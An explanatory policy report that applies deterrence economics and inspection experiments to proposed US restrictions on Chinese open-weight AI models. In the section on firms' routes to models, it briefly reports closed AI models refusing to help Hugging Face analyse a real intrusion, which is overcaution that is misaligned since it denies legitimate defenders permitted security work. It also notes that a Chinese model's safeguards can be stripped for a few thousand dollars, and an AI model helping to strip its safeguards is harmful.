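# Would restrictions on open-weight AI models deter firms? What deterrence research suggests

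## The restrictions under discussion and the firms they would affect

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine what the model produces. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model and modify it. The leading American models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are closed. Customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back, and the company can end their access at any time. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

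Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main public repository for such models, found that a Chinese laboratory had released the largest and most capable one in almost every month of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. American firms have adopted these models, and officials and members of Congress have spent the second half of 2026 discussing how to limit their use. Almost all the proposals are partial restrictions, meaning rules that cover only some open-weight models, users or uses and leave the rest lawful. The model files would still be available on the internet.

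Research on deterrence can help assess whether such a rule would change which models firms run or mostly lead them to keep quiet about it. This research separates the certainty of punishment, the probability that an authority detects and penalises a violation, from its severity, the size of the penalty. General deterrence is the effect of punishing one firm on the behaviour of other firms. Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that received it.

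### Three routes to the same model

A firm can download an open-weight model and run it on machines it owns or rents, which keeps its prompts and data under its control. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a cybersecurity test. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the company first tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A firm with its own copy also avoids the risk of someone cutting off its access to the model. Foreign customers faced this in June 2026, when the US government briefly suspended their access to Anthropic's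 newest models.

Self-hosting the most capable open models at full capacity takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). One large model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smaller models need far less hardware.

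Most firms that want a very large model therefore go through an intermediary. A cloud host runs the weights on its own servers and charges by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A router such as OpenRouter passes each request to one of many hosts, so a customer can change models with very little work. The host may be American, in which case the data need not leave the United States, or it may be the developer's own service in China.

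Hosts also have legal dealings with developers that a self-hosting firm can often avoid. A former State Department official notes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds, and that data access and the auditing of token counts are still unsettled.

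The last way firms come to use open weights is by buying a product built on them. A software vendor takes published weights, trains them further on its own material and sells the result. This is a derivative model, meaning one made from another by further training, compression or merging. Thomson Reuters announced in August 2026 that it would move document-review work from Claude to its own Thomson-1, a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, trained its Harvey Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and reported that it beat leading American systems on complex legal tasks. A law firm that subscribes to Harvey may thus rely on Chinese weights without having chosen them, as may programmers who use Cursor or Windsurf, two coding tools that have integrated Zhipu's models.

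The routes differ in who knows which model is running. A firm that hosts its own model may be the only party that knows. A hosting company has its customers' account and billing records. When a firm buys a product, the vendor knows which model it uses, but the firm knows only if the vendor discloses it.

### Six per cent or thirty

The two most quoted adoption figures differ widely. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks AI spending across its customers. Nolan reports that 6.1% of the AI-spending businesses in Ramp's index paid a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. On OpenRouter, Chinese models have accounted for more than 30% of US companies' tokens every week since February 2026, peaking at 46%. Their share averaged 11% over the year before and was 4.5% in early 2025.

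Both figures can be right, because Ramp counts firms and OpenRouter counts text. Ramp counts a business once, whether it spends fifty dollars or five million. On OpenRouter, a single heavy user can outweigh hundreds of light ones, and cheap models attract bulk work that uses many tokens. Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative, because they signed up for a service whose main attraction is easy switching. Suppose 1,000 firms buy AI and 61 pay a serving platform. If those 61 send a third of their platform tokens to Chinese models, Chinese models' share of all the tokens the 1,000 firms use could still be a few per cent, since the other 939 may buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic.

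Ramp's figure both overcounts and undercounts firms that use Chinese models. It includes firms that use a serving platform only for American or European open models. It misses firms that download Qwen for free and run it on ordinary rented servers, as well as the Harvey subscriber, whose payment looks like any other software bill. American closed models remain the default purchase. In July, 43.5% of businesses in the index paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian saw no reduction in spending on either.

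Most companies would lose little today from a restriction on Chinese weights. The burden would fall on AI start-ups, software vendors that build on open models, companies with very large volumes of routine work, and organisations that cannot send their data to anyone else. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated jointly for seven months, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Cursor's developer Anysphere. They concluded on 20 November that use was already wide and that much of it was hard to track.

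That second finding makes it hard to judge a restriction by its results. If OpenRouter's Chinese share collapsed after a ban, the cause might be substitution, with firms switching to a lawful product. It might also be concealed use, with firms or their employees still running the restricted model but hiding it, for instance by moving it from a router to their own servers. Neither index would show which had happened.

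### What officials and legislators have proposed

The proposals respond to two complaints. The first is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denies having built Kimi K3 that way. The second complaint is that the models themselves are a security risk. The House committees cite Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which can build complete cyberattack tools without human help. It performs comparably to an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Concerns about distillation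 naturally lead to action against developers, while concerns about security lead to rules about who may run which models, and the current proposals mix the two.

| Instrument | Who would have to obey | Use within its reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Anyone who exports to the listed developer | Dealings between American firms and the developer | Zhipu is on the list; no listing over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
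| Security advisory | Nobody | Every route, by persuasion | Agencies issued one on distillation in September 2026 |
| Liability for hosts | Cloud hosts | Hosted use | Officials dropped the idea |
| Supply-chain rule | Hosts and routers | Hosted use, and products that depend on it | Officials dropped draft rules; the legal authority remains |
| Safety tests as a condition of market access | Developers, and firms that offer their models | Hosted use and bought products | Proposal |
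| Public disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | Every route, if firms report honestly | Under discussion in November 2026 |
| Defence procurement bans | Defense Department | What the department runs or buys | One in force; a further clause in the Senate's 2027 bill |

Several of these ideas predate the alarm over Kimi K3. Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* that the administration had considered the first four in 2025, and that officials wary of stifling innovation had blocked them all. Some of those officials have since left, and the hawks have become more vocal.

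The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. Axios's source expected that listing the Chinese laboratories would in effect cut off American access to their models. The legal basis for that expectation is doubtful, because the list governs what Americans send to a listed firm, and published weights come from the firm. A company can download its copy from a repository in the United States without contacting the developer. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it a "puzzling idea" to use export controls on imports.

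Zhipu's case gives reason to doubt that placing a company on the Entity List deters firms from using its models. Zhipu was already listed when Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 and published an account of doing so. The listing also did not keep Zhipu's models out of Cursor and Windsurf. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, daily token volume for GLM 5.2 grew 27-fold in the model's first week.

A listing could still matter to a large cloud provider that wanted a managed service with the developer's support, because any software or technical data it sent to China in return might need a licence. Blocking sanctions from the Treasury would go further, since they forbid most dealings with the target, including payments. In July, Uren thought the administration was almost certain to list some Chinese companies. Zhou (2026) observed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that,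 by 15 October, the administration had listed none over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly warned that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The warning is about protecting American models, whereas the advisory that officials had shelved in 2025 would have discouraged companies from using Chinese ones. But two days later WaterISAC, which passes security notices to water utilities, circulated the warning to organisations that have no frontier models to protect but may well be choosing an AI supplier.

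**Rules for intermediaries.** The shelved executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Few hosts would sign such a guarantee. Microsoft, the one major provider to have said publicly that it tested a Chinese model before hosting it, now tells customers that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The liability would probably lead hosts to drop all Chinese models, even harmless ones. This would be overcompliance, which occurs when firms give up lawful conduct to avoid breaking a rule with vague limits or large penalties.

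The supply-chain route has a firmer legal basis. Under its programme for information and communications technology and services, the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions with suppliers controlled by a foreign adversary. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Following the Kaspersky precedent would mean naming Moonshot or Alibaba, while following the vehicle precedent would mean defining a class of model and a set of uses. Either approach could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or routing requests to servers in China. A regulator would find a manageable number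 of large, visible firms doing these things.

**Safety tests.** *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would make market access for every capable model, American or Chinese, depend on tests for cyberattack, biological-weapon and loss-of-control risks. China already screens models before public release, though mainly for political content. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body to run such tests, and the proposed Great American AI Act would assign them to vetted auditors under the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would start with voluntary standards, which cloud providers and large buyers would adopt first and federal procurement rules would include later. Under either plan, people could still download a model that failed the tests or was never submitted. The requirement would constrain hosts and vendors, but it would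 constrain a self-hosting firm only if someone checked whether it complied.

The newest idea would let companies keep using Chinese models but make them say so on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that three people told Reuters the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen, would be among the companies affected. Officials hope to discourage use through embarrassment and so avoid a fight with industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration. The rule would depend on companies honestly disclosing the fact they would have most reason to hide.

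Congress has only one ban now in force, and it covers defence. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer, or suppliers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for research, evaluation and some national-security work. The section applies mainly to government, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, but vendors must also comply with it in what they deliver to the department.

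A ban that names developers is weakest on derivative models. Thomson-1 has an American name and owner, and a list of Chinese companies does not settle whether it counts as Chinese. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a clause on derivative models. Section 1634 of the same bill, in Bill Sponsor's text of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require the largest AI contractors to report on the security of the models they use, including other companies' models, and to recertify the information every 90 days.

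The derivative clause could still be dropped. By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version was the text its Armed Services Committee had approved (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The clause will become law only if it is in the final text that both chambers agree on.

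Other bills are at earlier stages. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would create a public list of foreign companies that extract American models and make those companies eligible for the Entity List and blocking sanctions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would extend a procurement ban to all federal agencies (MeriTalk, 2025). A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). These bills and the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed them.

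The Chinese government may itself reduce the supply of open models. Uren and the House committees both cite reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Webster judges that it has embraced open releases without deciding how to weigh them against security. Any limits would affect future models, while those already published would remain available.

### Two predictions

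The first prediction is that a ban on downloadable weights cannot work. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former official, makes this case most clearly, arguing that weights on a company's own server "cannot be recalled by a prohibition" and that a rush to ban the models would fail. It also favours supply-chain rules for hosts and routers, so the prediction applies to copies that firms run themselves, while regulators could still reach intermediaries. The chairmen of the two House committees partly agree with the premise, saying that derivative models are far harder to trace than the Huawei equipment American carriers had to remove from their networks.

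The second prediction is that no ban is necessary. Axios's sources expected procurement rules, the threat of Entity List action and public pressure to make companies abandon Chinese models, which one of them called "slower and more durable" than a prohibition. The disclosure plan is based on the same belief. Some opponents of restrictions share that belief and are worried by it. A source close to the administration told Axios that even measures short of a ban would have a chilling effect on companies that rely on these models. Axios gave one reason for doubt, the scarcity of strong American alternatives at a comparable price.

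The industry's position doesn't fit either prediction neatly. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", as Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. The letter had 179 signatories, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. They asked for continued access to open models "already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards". The signatories assume that restrictions would change what firms do, since a rule that everyone ignored would not stifle competition. Many of them also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies run open models and, according to press reports in August, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

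Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights, favours measures against distillation by companies based in "an authoritarian state", and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* interprets this position as a way to remove Anthropic's main open competitors while sparing American and European ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here because Kratsios has named its Fable 5 as the model that Moonshot distilled. Its approach assumes that a government can act effectively against particular developers even after their weights are public, which contradicts the first prediction.

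Under the first prediction, a company that runs Qwen on its own servers will keep using it after a ban because it expects no one to find out. Under the second, the same company will stop before any rule exists because a customer, an insurer or a congressional committee might ask about it.

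## The economic theory of deterrence, applied to a firm choosing a model

In economic theory, a company that runs Qwen on its own servers would compare what the model saves it with what it expects to lose by keeping it after a ban. The economist Gary Becker first published the standard version of this comparison in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that work, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offenders have the same motives as other people but face different gains and losses. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary.

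For a firm choosing an AI model, let G be the yearly gain from using the restricted model instead of the best lawful one. Let p be the certainty of punishment and F its severity, so that the expected penalty is p × F. A firm that breaks the rule may also lose customers, contracts or insurance, and E stands for the expected value of those losses. The firm complies when

p × F + E ≥ G.

Firms differ in G. In the simplest model in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a firm complies if its cost of complying is no higher than the expected penalty. Raising the fine therefore affects only firms whose G lies between the old expected penalty and the new one. If most firms would give up Chinese models for almost nothing and a few would pay millions to keep them, doubling the fine might change nobody's decision.

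### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a firm pays $1.0 million a year for a closed model and could do the same work with a restricted open-weight model for $0.3 million. G is then $0.7 million. If the authorities have a 2% chance each year of catching and penalising the firm, the fine must exceed $35 million, or 50 times the annual saving, for compliance to be cheaper on average.

Now suppose a lawful open model can do the work for $0.4 million. The firm would give up only $0.1 million by switching to it, so a $5 million fine is enough to deter it, even though the government has not improved its enforcement.

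| Chance of a penalty each year | Fine needed when the closed model is the only lawful option (G = $0.7m) | Fine needed when a lawful open model costs $0.4m (G = $0.1m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $140m | $20m |
| 2% | $35m | $5m |
| 10% | $7m | $1m |
| 50% | $1.4m | $0.2m |

A partial restriction therefore has an advantage over a ban on all open-weight models, provided that the models it leaves lawful are good enough. Axios doubted that there are many strong American alternatives at a comparable price, and if they are scarce, G is larger. G also depends on more than price. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 in July after the closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in, so its gain was the value of understanding the break-in quickly.

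A government contractor may comply even without a fine. If using the restricted model gives it a 5% chance of losing contracts worth $50 million in profit, its expected loss is $2.5 million, more than three times the $0.7 million saving. If the $50 million is revenue and the contractor earns a 10% margin, the expected loss is only $0.25 million, and the contractor would keep the restricted model unless it also had the $0.4 million alternative.

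Firms can also spend money to lower p. Heyes calls this investing in "uninspectability", and one of his examples is a factory that adds clean but useless equipment so that an inspector taking samples is less likely to find the illegal outlet. Moving a Chinese model from a router to the firm's own servers would have a similar effect. If the move cost an extra $0.2 million a year and cut the chance of a penalty from 2% to 0.5%, the firm would still save $0.5 million a year after paying for it. With a $35 million fine, its expected penalty would be $0.175 million a year, so it would choose concealed use. Only a fine of $100 million would stop it. If the $0.4 million lawful model were available, hiding would cost more than the $0.1 million the Chinese model would save, and the firm would switch.

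Heyes finds that more thorough inspections push firms towards operations that are easier to inspect, while more frequent inspections or harsher penalties can push them towards concealment, sometimes enough to reduce compliance. He also describes Nowell and Shogren's 1994 model of illegal waste dumping, in which firms can pay to contest enforcement. In that model, making legal disposal cheaper always reduces illegal dumping, but raising the fine may increase it. Cohen's 1998 review, *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, cites an estimate that banning the legal disposal of used oil and requiring recycling instead would significantly increase illegal dumping.

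### Rare large fines and frequent small ones

A 2% chance of a $35 million fine and a 20% chance of a $3.5 million fine have the same expected value. Governments have a reason to prefer the first, because catching offenders takes staff, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders care only about expected value, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those who are caught.

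A risk-averse manager fears a 2% chance of losing $35 million more than a 20% chance of losing $3.5 million, although the expected loss is the same, because losing $35 million hurts more than ten times as much as losing $3.5 million. Severity therefore has more effect than certainty on a risk-averse manager, and less effect on a risk-seeking one. Becker applied this to the common observation that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. If that is right, he reasoned, offenders must be risk-seeking, at least over the range of punishments they face.

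*When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman 2005), a report for the US Justice Department, bases its explanation on psychology. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and they give too little weight to penalties far in the future. Giving up a cheap model is a certain loss this year, while a fine might arrive years later. But the same research on choice under risk finds that people overweight small probabilities, which would make a 2% chance of a fine more frightening than it should be. The psychology therefore doesn't settle whether a given manager would take the risk. A start-up with eight months of cash left has more reason to gamble than a listed company with a legal department.

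The start-up also has little to lose. If it owns $3 million, a 2% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $60,000, even if the maximum fine is far larger than $3 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Large companies can also limit what they stand to lose, and Heyes cites evidence that American corporations have moved environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. A company could use a Chinese model through such a subsidiary unless the law made the parent company liable.

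Large fines also face political limits. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) point out in *Escalation of Scrutiny* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is constrained by legal caps and bankruptcy law, and that it would lose public support if it closed plants over small breaches. When fines are small, deterrence requires a higher chance of detection. Stansbury (2021) calculates how high under American labour law in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA and the NLRA*. Most firms that violate the federal wage law pay relatively small penalties, so the law can deter only firms that think detection is very likely. If a rule on AI models made a firm repay what it had saved plus the same amount again, the rule would deter the firm only if it expected at least a 50% chance of having to pay.

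### Why firms comply when fines are small

Economists make strong assumptions when they apply the basic model to companies. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, lists four: firms are fully informed, laws define misconduct clearly, legal punishment is the main reason to comply, and agencies make the best use of their resources. After two decades of testing deterrence models, he concluded that these assumptions capture "a very small, albeit important, part of a much larger picture".

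In 1995 the EPA's median administrative fine was between $5,000 and $10,000, yet Cohen cites a study that put average compliance in the American pulp and paper industry at 75% in the early 1980s. Economists call this mix of low fines and high compliance the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988. In his model, the agency sorts firms by their record, and a firm that fails an inspection moves to a group that faces more inspections, higher fines or both. Much of the compliance comes from firms trying to stay out of that group, so the agency collects few fines.

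In the worked example, suppose a first offence brings no fine but puts the firm on a watch list for four years, during which audits and delayed approvals cost it $3 million a year. The listing then costs the firm as much as a $12 million fine. At p = 2%, the expected loss is $0.24 million, enough to deter the firm with a $0.1 million gain but not the one with a $0.7 million gain.

Blundell and colleagues estimated how much such escalation matters. The EPA puts serious and repeat offenders into a "high priority" group, where they face closer scrutiny until they fix every violation. After a Texas refinery entered the group in 2011, the agency doubled its fine for a minor release of a type that had previously drawn smaller fines. Using more than 2.3 million quarterly plant records, the economists simulated enforcement without escalation and found that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total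 fines stayed the same. The estimate comes from a model of how plants would respond, and those plants could expect regular inspections, which no agency carries out for AI models.

*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's explanation depends heavily on firms being identical and the agency knowing their compliance costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the two-group scheme in a laboratory and found that participants changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts.

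The paradox may be weaker than it looks. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, call it a hypothesis rather than an established fact. In their Norwegian data, minor violations were common and agencies rarely punished them, while serious violations were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, much as Becker's theory would predict. Official records can also overstate compliance, because agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. Cohen cites a 1979 government audit which found that only 200 of 921 supposedly compliant pollution sources were complying. A register of firms using restricted models would have the same flaw, since an unchecked self-hosting firm would look compliant.

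If the effect is real, it should be strongest among firms that deal with the government repeatedly. *Regulatory dealing* offers an alternative to Harrington's account. It proposes that an agency tolerates some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. A large cloud provider needs export licences, security approvals and federal contracts, so officials can reward or punish it in many ways besides a fine. A small software company running Qwen on a rented server may have no such dealings, and no official in a position to put it on a watch list.

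### More violators than investigators

So far p has been fixed. In practice an agency has limited staff, so each additional violator lowers the chance that it will reach any particular one. Kleiman calls this enforcement swamping. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of a school classroom. A teacher can deal with one child who throws a spitball but not with a whole class that is misbehaving, and the children learn that they can get away with it.

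Suppose 1,000 firms would each gain $0.1 million from using a restricted model. The fine is $4 million, and the agency has the staff to identify and penalise 20 violators a year. If all 1,000 firms use the model, each has a 2% chance of a penalty and an expected loss of $80,000, so they all continue. If only 100 use it, the chance is 20% and the expected loss is $800,000, so they stop. Violation spreads when more than 800 firms use the model, because the expected loss is then smaller than the gain, and compliance spreads when fewer do. The same law and budget can therefore sustain either outcome. If each firm gained $0.7 million, the threshold would fall to about 114 violators.

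In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) prove this formally for two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one of them. If both commit the same offence, each has a 50% chance of escaping investigation. Someone who offends alone is more likely to be investigated. When the temptation to offend is moderate, there are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both obey the law and one in which both offend.

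The House committees found that use of Chinese models was already widespread, so a rule covering every user would start with many violators and probably a low p. A rule covering only hosts and routers would start with few enough violators that a modest staff could watch them all. Kleiman recommends that an agency concentrate on a narrow target, tell those affected exactly what it will punish, and move its staff to the next target once violations have fallen. An agency might begin with hosts and go on to software vendors that build on Chinese weights. The method works only if firms notice the change in risk, and a firm that hosts its own model might reasonably conclude that the agency would never get to it.

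### Rules with unclear limits

Some boundaries of a partial restriction will be vague, such as how much further training turns a Chinese model into an American one, or which uses count as sensitive. Firms must choose a model before they know how a regulator or court will decide these questions.

The standard analysis, by Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, concerns a firm that decides how far to take a profitable but harmful activity without knowing where the legal limit lies. Let H be the harm, which the firm must pay for in full if a court finds it over the limit, and let q be the probability of that finding. Both rise as the firm goes further. At the level of activity that is best for society as a whole, the firm's gain from going slightly further is

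(1 − q) × H′ − q′ × H,

where H′ and q′ are the rates at which H and q rise. The first term is the part of the additional harm that the firm expects not to pay for, and it tempts the firm to go too far. The second is the added risk of having to pay for the entire harm, and it makes the firm hold back. If the second term is larger, the result is overcompliance.

The second term disappears if the firm pays only for the harm it causes beyond the legal limit, so overcompliance comes from penalties that are large even for the slightest breach. Calfee and Craswell show that overcompliance can occur even when courts aim at the right standard and err equally often in both directions.

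A hypothetical software vendor could save $0.7 million a year by using an American derivative of Qwen. Its lawyers see a 5% chance that the regulator would treat the model as Chinese, which would cost the vendor $20 million. The vendor publishes which model it uses, so detection is certain. Its expected loss of $1 million exceeds the saving, so it gives up a model that is 95% likely to be lawful. A similar firm that runs the model privately, with a 2% chance of detection, has an expected loss of only $20,000 and keeps it. A vague definition of a Chinese model therefore causes overcompliance mainly among firms whose model use is easy to detect.

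Selective enforcement makes vague rules more harmful to firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports a theoretical result that greater legal uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement. An agency with few investigators would probably enforce the law this way.

Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of covered models and a test for derivatives, and by setting small penalties for borderline cases. A precise test would also make it easier for firms to identify derivatives that fell just outside it and lawfully switch to them, but vendors could relabel or slightly alter a restricted model so that it also fell outside the test.

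### The executive, the lawyer and the engineer

The formula treats a firm as one decision maker, but several people influence the choice of model, and none of them receives all of G or pays all of F.

An executive whose bonus depends on this year's costs benefits from the cheap model now and may have left before any fine arrives. The company's lawyer gets no share of the saving but may be blamed for a violation, so they have reason to advise against even lawful models. An engineer may value a model because it works well or doesn't refuse a task. Suppose using it saves the engineer effort worth $5,000 a year but carries a 1% chance of losing a job worth $100,000 to them. The expected loss is $1,000, so the engineer keeps using the model. A $35 million fine on the company changes this calculation only if the company responds by watching its staff more closely or punishing them more severely.

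A restriction can thus produce a company policy against Chinese models alongside concealed use by employees. Cohen's review lends this some support. His research with Alexander found that publicly traded firms were less likely to commit corporate crimes when top managers' incentives closely matched those of shareholders. He infers that negligence or employee misconduct, rather than deliberate policy, probably causes many environmental violations at large public companies. Personal liability would give executives more reason to look for concealed use, but might also make them less willing to report it.

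Managers also overlook things. Scholz describes them as too busy to weigh every risk, so they choose familiar options that seem good enough and attend to whatever problem is most pressing. An inspection or a customer's question can change a firm's behaviour by bringing a neglected matter to a manager's attention, even if the penalty is trivial. The proposed disclosure rule might work partly this way, because a company would have to find out which models it used before it could disclose them.

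Some firms would break a rule without knowing it. Cohen cites a study of American factories that failed to file newly required reports on toxic emissions. It found considerable evidence of ignorance and some of evasion. A law firm could likewise be unaware that its software runs on Chinese weights. A fine couldn't then deter it from using them, but requiring the vendor to tell its customers which model it uses could.

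### Three numbers the theory does not supply

The inequality shows what a restriction would need to achieve, but predicting the result requires values for p, F and G. The United States has no general ban on using Chinese open-weight models, so F has no value outside special cases such as defence contracts. Adoption figures don't show how much a firm would pay to keep a Chinese model. That amount depends on the firm's tasks, its switching costs and the best lawful substitute.

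An analyst who knows two of the three numbers (the firm's gain, the fine and the probability of punishment, p) could calculate the third. For a firm that gains $0.1 million and faces a $1 million fine, p would have to be at least 10% to deter it, and the analyst could compare that figure with an agency's record of finding violations. But p also varies with the number of violators and with what firms spend on concealment, so a figure measured under one rule may not hold under a stricter one.

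Firms act on their own estimate of p. Cohen cites survey evidence that small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated the chance that the government would monitor them. Such a mistake could make a weak restriction effective for a time. Whether the effect lasted would depend on how firms revised their estimate after months without an inspection, or after hearing that a competitor had paid a fine.

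## Experiments on inspections, audits and fines

Researchers can measure how firms respond to a higher risk of punishment when an agency chooses at random which firms to inspect or warn. The chosen firms differ from the others only by chance, so any later difference between the groups can be attributed to the inspection or warning. The experiments described here concern workplace injuries, factory pollution and unpaid tax. None tests a ban on a product that firms can download free, so they apply to open-weight models only by analogy, and the analogy is closest where an inspector would have something to examine.

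### Random safety inspections

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the workplaces it inspects at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or the firms' survival.

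The same three researchers found a smaller effect in a larger sample. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. The study covered 13,251 workplaces entered in the lottery between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so the estimated effect of an inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries, at a cost of $3,400. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that were not selected, which would narrow the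 gap between the groups.

Both studies measure specific deterrence. Workplaces that the lottery doesn't select still know it exists, so any general deterrence affects both groups and doesn't show up in the comparison. A rule on AI models would depend mainly on general deterrence, because an agency would reach only a small share of the firms that could break it.

The effect of an inspection may also take years to appear. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 23 studies. In a randomised study of 1,402 workplaces, inspections had not reduced injuries after an average of 21 months. In a comparison of 818 workplaces, apparently the Californian sample, injuries were 13% lower after two years and 23% lower after four, but only the four-year difference was statistically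 significant. The reviewers rated all this evidence as low or very low quality. They considered the effect of fines uncertain and thought that longer or more frequent inspections probably did not improve compliance.

A firm can replace an AI model much faster than it can make a factory safer, so the delay may not apply to AI. But the firm can switch back once the inspector has left. Workers interviewed in the studies that Mischke and colleagues reviewed supported enforcement but doubted that it worked, because inspections were rare and an employer could fix a violation just long enough to mislead the inspector.

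### Twice as many visits in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let researchers increase its inspections of a random group of factories. Each factory in the group was sure of one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. The regulator could not choose where the extra inspectors went. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that inspections rose from about two to four a year per factory.

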